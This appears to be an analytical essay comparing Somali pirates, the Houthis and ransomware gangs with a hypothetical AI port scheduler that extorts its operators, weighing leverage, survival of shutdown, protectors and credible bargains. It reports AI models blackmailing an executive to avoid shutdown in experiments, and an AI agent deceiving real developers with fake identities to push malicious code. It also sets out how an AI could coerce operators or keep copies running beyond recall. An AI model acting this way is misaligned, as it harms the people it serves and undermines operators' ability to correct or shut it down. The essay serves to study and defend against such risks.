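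The Houthis had acted independently of Iran before. During Israel's war on Iran in June 2025, they largely stayed out of it, attacking Israel only once in the first weeks. When al-Houthi threatened Riyadh over the banks, Bar'el argued in *Iran's 'Ring of Fire' Has a Problem* (2024) that he was endangering Iran's whole regional strategy. Iran had restored relations with Saudi Arabia only the year before.

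The Houthis' terms for peace are another clue to how much control Iran has over them. Hürriyet Daily News lists seven points, which deal with airports, ports, oil money, prisoners and salaries, and none is a demand on Iran's behalf. The Houthis probably choose their own targets and timing, but they need Iranian parts and missiles to attack at all. Iran benefits when their interests match its own and can limit their leverage by withholding supplies, but it probably can't trade that leverage away without their consent.

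### What the pirates asked for

The Somali pirates pass the three-part test more easily than the Houthis, if money counts as a concession. In 154 cases they named a price and the shipowner paid it, clearly in response to the demand. Each demand went to a single firm, which could pay without a parliament's approval.

The Somali pirates won no policy concessions. Governments did change their policies because of piracy, but in ways that hurt the pirates. Afweyne complained about illegal fishing but settled for a ransom, and foreign trawlers kept coming. Even when Spain paid a ransom for the *Playa de Bakio*, the pirates don't seem to have asked its government for anything except money.

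## What an AI without weapons could threaten

Shipowners paid the Somali pirates, and Saudi Arabia pushed its Yemeni ally to give way over the banks, because refusing could have cost them more. The argument that an AI system could win concessions in the same way without weapons needs five premises:

1. The AI stands where others must pass.
2. It can make passage costly.
3. It survives the response.
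4. It can receive what it demands.
5. The people it threatens believe that it will stop if they give in.

"Passage" here means using any service that people depend on, such as a payment system or a port. Pirates who held a ship off a friendly stretch of coast met all five conditions. The Houthis meet the first three but have had trouble turning their threats into money or lasting concessions.

An AI would have to meet all five conditions. If it had an 80 percent chance of meeting each one and they were independent, it would have only about a one in three chance of meeting them all. They aren't quite independent, because a system that many people rely on can do more harm and is also harder to turn off. Still, someone who finds every condition plausible should be less sure that an AI could meet all five than that it could meet any one of them.

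### Power over a network

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how the United States coerces other countries through networks that private companies built for their own convenience. Banks joined the SWIFT messaging network largely because other banks used it. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 financial institutions. A bank that leaves on its own loses its connection to the rest, so SWIFT has become a hub, a point in a network with far more connections than most others.

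A state with authority over a hub can watch what goes through it, which the two political scientists call the panopticon effect, or cut an opponent off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal control of the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the operator orders. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT. On the internet, American agencies could make companies hand over information but had no legal means of making them cut off another country.

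The pirates and the Houthis had no legal authority over shipping companies, so they used violence. An embedded AI system, one that runs part of a service that others depend on, would have neither legal authority nor weapons. Its power would come from doing the work. If it stopped, the operator's orders would have no effect until someone else took over the job.

Employees sometimes have this kind of power. In October 2024, about 45,000 dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. Their employers had offered a raise of about 50 percent over six years, and the strike ended with a tentative deal for 62 percent. The dockworkers had no weapons, but nobody could train 45,000 replacements in a week. They also had legal protection and a union that could sign a contract. An AI has neither, and software is much easier to replace than a trained workforce if a rival product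 exists.

Customers can also anticipate a chokepoint and avoid it. In the 1970s, the New York bank that later became Citibank developed a messaging system that it hoped to sell to other banks. According to Farrell and Newman, its competitors worried about depending on it, so they built SWIFT instead and owned it jointly. Companies that now buy AI from a handful of developers could do something similar, or at least avoid giving all their work to one system. If any of four competitors could take over an AI's job the next morning, the AI does not hold a position like the Houthis', however much work it handles.

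### What a port scheduler could demand

Suppose an embedded AI schedules ships at five ports, which together receive 40 ships a day. It assigns berths, pilots, tugs and cranes. One morning it refuses to keep working unless the ports meet some demand.

The cost of the ports' next best option limits what the AI can get, just as the cost of sailing around Africa limits what anyone can charge at the Bab el-Mandeb. That option is to have staff schedule ships by hand until a rival system is running. If they can handle 80 percent of normal traffic, eight ships a day would go unserved.

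That figure is a guess informed by some experience. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled most of Maersk's computers. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said in January 2018 that the company had rebuilt its network in ten days, and that volumes had dropped by only 20 percent because people worked around the problem. The attack still cost Maersk as much as $300 million.

Each of the eight ships can wait at anchor for $60,000 a day or go to another port for $200,000, including the extra sailing and moving the cargo overland. When the new system is ready, the ports work at 110 percent of their normal rate and clear four waiting ships a day.

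If the switch takes one day, eight ships are waiting at the end of it, and the ports need two more days to clear them. The ships wait a combined 12 days, which costs $720,000. If the switch takes 30 days, 240 ships are waiting at the end of it, and the ports need 60 more days to clear them. The combined wait is then 10,800 days, which costs $648 million. A switch that takes 30 times as long costs 900 times as much because the queue grows longer and lasts longer.

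In practice the ports would send ships elsewhere well before that. Diverting eight ships a day costs $1.6 million a day, so the total rises only in proportion to the number of days.

| Time needed to switch | All surplus ships wait | All surplus ships divert | Most the ports should pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | $720,000 | $1.6 million | $720,000 |
| One week | $35 million | $11 million | $11 million |
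| One month | $648 million | $48 million | $48 million |

Even if the ports needed a month to switch systems, the AI could demand at most about a third of what the Somali pirates collected in 2011. The ports should probably pay much less than that, because they would want to replace the system after such a threat anyway, and paying would only prevent a queue while they did it.

The cost depends heavily on the assumptions that staff can handle 80 percent of the traffic and that ships can divert cheaply to a nearby port. Staff who have not scheduled a ship in years may handle only 20 percent, in which case a month of diversions costs $192 million. If the same AI also schedules the neighbouring ports, and a diversion therefore costs $1 million, a month costs $240 million even if staff handle 80 percent. An AI's leverage depends more on whether the alternative ports use the same system than on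 how important one port is.

The ports can also prepare by running regular drills and keeping a rival system on standby. Suppose this costs $2 million a year and shortens the switch from a month to a day. It would save about $47 million each time the AI stopped, so it would be worth the money if the chance of that in any year was above roughly 4 percent. Ordinary software failures alone might justify the expense.

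### Comparing the threats with a threat to kill

The port's AI could go further than refusing to work and do the work badly. This might do more damage than a refusal, since nobody will start replacing the AI until the problem is noticed. But hidden sabotage can't coerce anyone, because the victims have to know that they are being harmed and what would make it stop. Once the AI tells them, they can start replacing it, though they also have to check its earlier work.

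Damaging data is a stronger threat if the ports have poor backups, since ports with good backups would lose only a few hours of records. Like a pirate who kills his hostages, an AI that carries out this threat also gives up its leverage.

A threat to expose secrets is different because switching systems doesn't remove it. A port can replace its scheduler in a day, but the old one might still publish the port's secrets. But the harm depends on the secret, and many organizations have none that would ruin them. A victim can also end the threat by accepting the embarrassment and disclosing the secret first.

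The pirates' threat was stronger than any a port-scheduling AI could make, mainly because they could kill the crew, a loss that no backup or rival supplier can make up for. The danger to the crew also gave owners a respectable reason to pay. A port would find it harder to defend paying its own software to go back to work.

An AI without weapons can still harm people. If it runs part of a hospital or a power grid, its refusal to work could kill someone. The second premise is much easier to satisfy in such places, so the managers have more reason to keep staff who can do the work by hand.

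### Blackmail in a fictional company

Experiments offer some evidence on whether an AI that could make such threats would do so. In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published experiments on 16 models from several companies. In the best-known one, a model handling email for a fictional firm read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Nobody suggested that it use this information. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80 percent and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

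In a post partly reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Anthropic reported that models from every major developer it tested were willing to do something harmful at least sometimes. It added that it knew of no such case in real use.

Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived. It left the model almost no other way to avoid being shut down, and it put the affair and the shutdown side by side in a small set of emails. Some of the models may have suspected a test. In one variant, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that the model behaves worse when it thinks the harm is real. But a model may also write such things to justify a choice it was going to make anyway.

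Francesca Gomez reran the scenario later in 2025, in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, with ten models and 66,600 samples. Without safeguards, the models chose blackmail 39 percent of the time on average. When Gomez gave them an outside channel for objections, with a guaranteed pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1 percent. So the result replicates, but it depends heavily on the model having no better option.

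Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), made a broader criticism that year in *Lessons from a Chimp*. They compared research on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied on striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls. Some of this research deserves the criticism, but Gomez's experiment is the kind of comparison they were asking for.

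The results of these experiments are evidence that some models will make a threat under pressure. None of the experiments tested whether blackmail works or how much it could gain, because the executive was fictional and never had to choose between giving in and a scandal.

### The software maintainer

In July 2026 a model put pressure on real people during a hacking exercise run by AISI, a government body that tests advanced AI. AISI ran the exercise 122 times on a simulated network with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and turning off the developers' filters against misuse. In ten runs an agent acted against people or organizations outside the exercise, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms this figure.

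In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project whose developers were not involved in the exercise. It posed as a human programmer, emailed them, and created a second false identity to vouch for the code. An outside developer tested other code from the model in isolation and warned the project's developers that it was malicious, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The maintainer, who decides which changes enter the project, refused the submission. The model was still pressing the developers when it used up its computing allowance.

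Mythos 5 deceived and nagged the maintainer but did not coerce them. It controlled nothing the maintainer needed, and the maintainer lost nothing by refusing. The maintainer held the chokepoint, if anyone did, and the model was trying to get past it. The incident is therefore weak evidence for the second premise. It is much better evidence that a model may try, without being told to, to manipulate real strangers in order to finish a task.

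Mythos 5 often wrote that its targets were simulated, so AISI tested whether it had made a mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, replayed the run with simulated responses, starting just before the model submitted the code. They edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. After about four such edits, the model usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm someone and was out of bounds. It still continued the attack in every sample, even with 16 edits. When the researchers explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 samples.

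Other models behaved similarly. Six of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that doing so would cause harm. This mismatch between words and behaviour depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in three models.

Anthropic's own replays seem more reassuring, but only about the period before the attack began. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays from early in the run, but in only 13 percent after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, it stopped on its own in 2 percent of replays, and in 5 percent when the transcript made clear that the developers were real. The two investigations' findings are compatible if a warning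 mostly works before the model has settled on a plan. But the investigations edited different things, so this is only a plausible reading.

Newer Anthropic models began the attack in 0 to 13 percent of replays. AISI could not tell whether they were better aligned or better at noticing a test. In September, however, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

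These tests can't show how often a deployed AI would do anything similar. The testers chose a hard problem, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended solution, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Mythos 5 is also available only by invitation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Some evidence suggests that serious cases are rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mainly from tests and training, for signs that a model had reached the open internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first scan had flagged. The search found four incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and nothing else as serious. But four in 481 million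 is not the risk per task, because most of those models presumably had no internet connection through which they could harm anyone.

### Force that belongs to other people

An AI could perhaps get people to use force for it. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who later joined Anthropic, argued in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems would not need bodies, because they could earn money and get people to act for them through payment, persuasion or deception. He was thinking of very large numbers of AI systems, and estimated that the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies for a year.

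The Somali financiers are a precedent for part of this, since they stayed at home while other men boarded the ship. But they relied on clans and militias on shore to enforce their claims. An AI that hired armed men would have no such enforcers, so the men could keep the proceeds or report their employer. The AI would first need a protector, who would want a large share of the proceeds.

A state or an armed group might supply the force an AI lacks, but it can also withhold that force, as Iran can with the Houthis. A government receiving an AI's help would also have little reason to take the AI's demands seriously, unless it could not get the same help from another system.

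Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical of this whole scenario. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what a system can do from the power that people give it. They argue that an AI will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. An AI that threatened people or hired thugs would lose its access long before people let it run a port.

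This describes careful organizations well, but an AI might work reliably for years and make its first threat only when it had something to threaten with. Organizations are also not always careful. AISI admitted that it had kept allowing internet access because the risk had been acceptable with earlier models, and that it had been too slow to reconsider as the models improved. A port operator could make the same mistake, since even a body that exists to test dangerous AI made it.

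Still, hired violence is the part of the argument with the least evidence. The closest example from the 2026 incident is that Mythos 5 sent people messages to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. Persuading someone to board a ship is much harder than persuading them to open a file. Karnofsky may be right about a world with hundreds of millions of capable AIs, but we can infer little from his argument about what one AI port scheduler could do.

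### Would insurers make the threat bigger?

Underwriters raised the price of insuring voyages off Yemen on the day the Houthis made a threat, before the group had fired at anything. Insurers already worry about AI, so they might also spread alarm by raising premiums when an AI makes a threat.

Insurers have so far responded mainly by excluding some of the risk from ordinary policies. Many marine policies contain a 2019 London clause that excludes losses when someone uses a computer to inflict harm, but keeps the cover for ordinary computer failures. The clause was evidently written with human attackers in mind. If a port's AI refused to work until somebody met its demands, lawyers could argue for years about whether that was an attack or a malfunction.

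Since March 2023 Lloyd's has also required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in late 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not a failure at one AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once.

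An uninsured port has more to lose from a stoppage, so it might pay more to end one. It also has more reason to buy a backup system in advance, which reduces what the AI can demand. The reduction from backups is likely to outweigh the extra willingness to pay where companies have time to prepare, and they usually would have time. Most cyber and liability policies run for a year, unlike war-risk cover for a voyage, so a single threat would not immediately change a customer's premium.

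Alarm among insurers would also hurt an embedded AI more than it hurt the Houthis. The Houthis often wanted to drive ships away, and they remain beside the strait whether or not any ships come. An embedded AI has leverage only while its customers keep using it. If insurers refused to cover ports that relied on a system known to make threats, the ports would replace it.

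## What an AI would need to survive, be paid and be believed

Whoever owns the computers can cut off a threatening AI's access from an office, so a port that wants to get rid of it doesn't have to send anyone to a hostile coast. This makes the third premise, surviving the response, much harder for an AI to meet than for the pirates or the Houthis. An AI that doesn't survive can't collect a payment or keep a promise either.

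### Data centres and the owner's switch

Clan elders controlled the beaches where pirates anchored, and the Houthis held enough territory to withstand 51 days of heavy American bombing. An AI runs on someone else's hardware in a data centre, usually in a country with working courts and police. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the AI is also the property of the company that made it. The company's leaders decide what happens to it, and the law backs them. They also have a commercial reason to replace it, because an owner gains by swapping a system that shares 40 percent of the owner's goals for one that shares 80 percent.

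A data centre is therefore close to the opposite of a safe base, because the AI's opponent already controls the ground.

An AI's owner can cut off access to it within about a day, as Anthropic did in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It disagreed with the order but complied. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that all customers had lost access by the next evening.

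The case is limited as evidence. The models had been out for only three days (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so few customers can have depended on them. The models also hadn't threatened anyone.

A navy has a harder job than an AI's operator, because it has to stop every attack, while the operator has to withdraw the system only once. If warships stop 99 percent of attacks, the chance that none of 150 attacks gets through is 0.99 to the power of 150, or 22 percent.

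Copies can reverse this advantage. Suppose 20 companies each run a copy of the same AI, and each has a 95 percent chance of shutting it down when the authorities ask. The chance that all 20 shut it down is 36 percent. The authorities would then have a problem similar to the navy's. With an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the files needed to run it, nobody can recall every copy.

But an AI can lose its hold on the port even if a copy of it survives. At least 11 of the suspected pirates escaped when Puntland's police retook the *Honour 25*, but they no longer had a tanker to ransom. Similarly, a copy of the port scheduler on a computer abroad can't assign a berth once the port has disconnected it. Many copies add leverage only if each one does work that somebody needs. The authorities may then hesitate to shut them all down, because that would hurt many users at once.

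### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The best-documented case of a slow withdrawal began in February 2026. Anthropic would not let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon would not accept those limits. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and allowed six months to switch to another provider. He wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage" by technology companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

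Claude was the first AI model the military had allowed on its classified networks, and many people there relied on it. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explained that swapping models takes minutes, but retraining the people who depend on them takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that in March some staff were "slow-rolling" the change, and others had gone back to searching data by hand in Excel. The software company Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, a system for intelligence analysis and targeting. One contractor's chief executive estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

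The Pentagon moved faster than that. Emil Michael, its technology chief, told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to iNews24, a South Korean news site. That was 220 days after Hegseth's order and about five weeks after the deadline.

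Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has a reason to say so, because customers buy Palantir's software partly so they can switch models, and Michael was defending his own department's decision. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, but blamed features missing from the Pentagon's platform, not the new models.

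If the five ports in the earlier example took 220 days to replace their scheduler, diverting eight ships a day would cost them $352 million, about as much as the Somali pirates collected from 2005 to 2012. The ports should need less than 220 days, because they don't have to certify software for classified networks.

The Pentagon kept using Claude during the handover, presumably because its quarrel was with the company's terms and not with anything the model had done. A port would have a harder time in this respect, because it could hardly let a scheduler that had just threatened it go on assigning berths for months. It would have to do without the system from the first day, when its staff are least prepared.

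Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake, and the department now uses several. Using several helps only if they don't fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down for thousands of users (Miller, 2026, *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*).

### Who would shelter an AI?

People in Somalia's trading ports turned pirates away because they had more legal income to lose than people on remote beaches, who took the pirates in. The same reasoning applies to anyone who might host an AI that extorts money. Suppose a large cloud company earns $500 million a year from ordinary customers and would lose a tenth of that if it hosted the AI. It would want more than $50 million, but the five ports should pay at most $48 million to avoid a one-month stoppage. A host that earns $10 million a year and would also lose a tenth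 would risk only $1 million.

So the firms or governments willing to host an AI would probably be those with little lawful business to lose, perhaps because they are already under sanctions. They would probably have less computing power. They also can't protect an AI's leverage the way a clan protected a captured ship, because the port can still disconnect the AI.

An AI might more easily find protection among people who already profit from it. The Pentagon staff who stalled protected Claude a little because they liked using it. Anthropic did much more for Fable 5. It argued publicly against the government's order, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that it had restored access worldwide by 1 July. But in September it lost a court appeal over the Pentagon's blacklisting, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting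 of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

None of these people were protecting an AI that had threatened anyone. A developer whose model tried to extort money from a port would probably withdraw it, because defending it would lose customers. But the developer might instead play down the threat or call it a malfunction, to save a valuable product. This could protect the model for a while if outsiders couldn't check the developer's account.

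A government could be a stronger protector. Before the final break in February, the Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a security risk and to use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force it to remove Claude's safeguards. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the threats contradictory because the second treated Claude as essential to national security (Defense One, 2026). The threats do conflict, but it is not unusual for a government to distrust a system and still want to keep it. A government might also tolerate an AI's threats if they affected only a rival country.

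Any protector that held the AI's hardware could also retrain the AI or replace it with a more obedient version, whereas a Somali elder couldn't change what a pirate wanted. The argument about 40 and 80 percent applies to protectors as much as to the original owner. An AI would therefore have reason to fear its protector, and a port that gave in to the AI might really be paying the protector.

### Money, computing power and policy

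The pirates wanted cash, and people on the coast were eager to sell them khat and cars. Nobody knows what an AI with its own goals would demand. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment the model tried to avoid being shut down, and in the 2026 incident Mythos 5 tried to get a maintainer to accept its code. Neither case involved a demand for money.

If an AI wanted money, a person or company would have to hold it, because an AI can't own property. Salib and Goldstein note that a contract between a human and an AI is unenforceable at best under present law, so the AI couldn't sue a holder who kept the money. The AI could promise the holder more profit later, but that promise would matter only if the holder expected the AI to stay in operation.

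Computing power would be more directly useful to an AI. Salib and Goldstein imagine humans trading it to an AI for a cure for a deadly cancer. But the supplier delivers computing power hour by hour and can stop at any time. Pirates could leave with the whole ransom, whereas an AI that extorted computing power would have to maintain its threat for as long as it wanted to run.

An AI would not need a bank account to benefit from a change of policy, and the victim may lose little by granting one. That is partly why Yemen's government gave in over the banks. But the victim can easily reverse the change. A port could promise not to replace its AI scheduler, then start testing a rival a few days later.

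Another problem with demanding to stay in service is that a port that agreed would still be using the AI that had threatened it. By contrast, pirates gave the ship back and left once the shipowner paid.

### Fearon's puzzle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both sides lose so much by fighting. Whatever the result of a war, the two sides could have agreed on a similar division beforehand and avoided those losses.

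*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates this with a country called Strongland that has an 80 percent chance of beating its neighbour, Weakville, in a war. Suppose the prize is worth $100 million and a war would cost each side $10 million. Strongland can expect $70 million from fighting, and Weakville can expect $10 million. Any deal that gives Strongland between $70 million and $90 million of the prize, and Weakville the rest, is better for both than war.

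Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational states might fail to reach such a deal. Each side knows things about its own strength and determination that it has reason to lie about, or one side can't credibly promise to keep the deal. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over prizes that seem impossible to divide are a version of the second problem.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to conflict between humans and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. Goldstein argues that both kinds of failure are especially likely in such a conflict. An AI's abilities are hard to measure, its inner workings are hard to interpret, and it may analyze the same information differently from a human.

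The same difficulty could arise with the port scheduler, though it is far less capable than an AGI. Suppose the AI believes that staff can handle only 20 percent of the traffic by hand, so a month without it would cost the ports $192 million. The ports think their staff can handle 80 percent, which would put the cost at $48 million. They would then find a demand for $100 million absurd, even though the AI considers it modest. Neither side has good reason to believe the other's estimate, because the AI gains by exaggerating how much the ports need it and the ports gain by denying it, much as shipowners pretended to be poor. The AI could prove its point by stopping work for a week, but the ports would start replacing it as soon as it stopped.

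Unlike navies facing pirates, operators can run a copy of the AI in the same situation many times and see whether it carries out its threat, as AISI did when it replayed the attack on the software maintainer. This should make an AI's determination easier to judge than Goldstein suggests, though less so if the model detects that it is being tested.

### Promises that neither side can enforce

Shifts in power make promises hard to believe. If an AI's abilities may suddenly grow, its promise to ask for nothing more next year isn't very credible, because by then it may be able to get more. Humans who expect this have a reason to act while they are still stronger. The port's promise is also hard to believe, because the port needs the AI today but has no reason to keep its word once a replacement is ready. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein argue that humans can't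 credibly promise to respect an AI's right not to be shut down, particularly as AI improves.

Their longer article describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) sets up a similar game. Humans either trust the AI or strike first, and the AI either cooperates or fights. The outcome depends on Δ, the AI's incentive to fight. If Δ is zero or more, the only stable outcome is conflict. If Δ is negative and humans trust the AI, its best choice is to cooperate. Fear can raise Δ, because an AI that expects an attack has less to lose by fighting.

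These models are about systems that could do humanity enormous harm. For a port scheduler that would certainly lose a fight with its owner, Δ should be well below zero, which makes open conflict unlikely but also makes the AI's threat less frightening.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue. These rights would not make a general peace treaty believable, because a breach might leave nobody able to sue, but they could make small trades believable, because a side that cheated would lose the profit from later trades. They think the value of continued trade would eventually outweigh anything either side could gain by attacking.

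The pirates became credible in a similar way. Suppose each honest deal is worth *v* to a seller, and another deal follows with probability *δ*. The expected value of the later deals is then *v* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*). If cheating would end those deals, the seller has a financial reason to stay honest only if they wouldn't gain more than that by cheating.

| Chance of another deal | Expected number of later deals | Their value at $3 million each |
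| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 9 | $27 million |
| 50% | 1 | $3 million |
| 10% | 0.11 | $330,000 |

An investor who expected to finance many hijackings was near the top of this table, while an AI that makes one large demand is near the bottom, because the ports will want to remove it whether or not it keeps its word. A record of small, honest deals could help it, but extortion is a poor way to build one, because the first successful threat would give every other customer a reason to buy a backup.

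Many copies of one model might share a reputation, as the pirate gangs did. A copy at one port could then point to another port where the system went back to work after getting what it wanted. But the gangs kept finding new victims without shipowners' consent, while customers choose which AI to use, and a model known for keeping bargains with its victims would also be known for making threats.

An AI may also be able to win belief without relying on reputation. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* considers agents that limit their own later choices in a way others can verify, or that exchange proof of their commitments through a third party both sides trust. Software might eventually be better at this than people, because an inspector can examine a program but not a clan elder's intentions. For now, an AI whose workings are hard to interpret can't offer much proof. London lawyers and insurers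 acted much like a trusted third party in ransoms, but few reputable firms would want to guarantee an AI's extortion, and sanctions law might forbid it if the AI's host were under sanctions.

### Does any of this work without bodily harm?

The pirates and the Houthis relied on bodily harm at every step. Armed men held the crews and the coast. Insurers reacted to a mere announcement in July 2026, but that came after years of sinkings and deaths. Without the ability to hurt people, neither group would have had anything to sell. On this view, an AI that stops working is like a supplier in a contract dispute, and comparing it to pirates makes it sound far more powerful than it is.

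Ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a victim's computer files and charge for the key, are the best evidence against this objection. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide broke into the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline and paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin. The gang hadn't threatened violence, but it could make refusal expensive, and the company believed it enough to pay. DarkSide came close to meeting all five premises without any weapons.

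The details are less encouraging for an AI. The gang's unlocking tool worked so slowly that Colonial relied largely on its own backups, and the FBI recovered about $2.3 million of the payment a month later. DarkSide put pressure on Colonial without violence, but its members were people who needed the protection of a state's borders. They apparently lived in or near Russia, where American police couldn't arrest them.

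So the objection is wrong about making refusal costly and mostly right about survival. Somali pirates could at least shoot at the police, while an AI without weapons would need someone else to stop a technician who has orders to turn it off. If a government did that, the AI would have an armed protector, but only for as long as the government chose.
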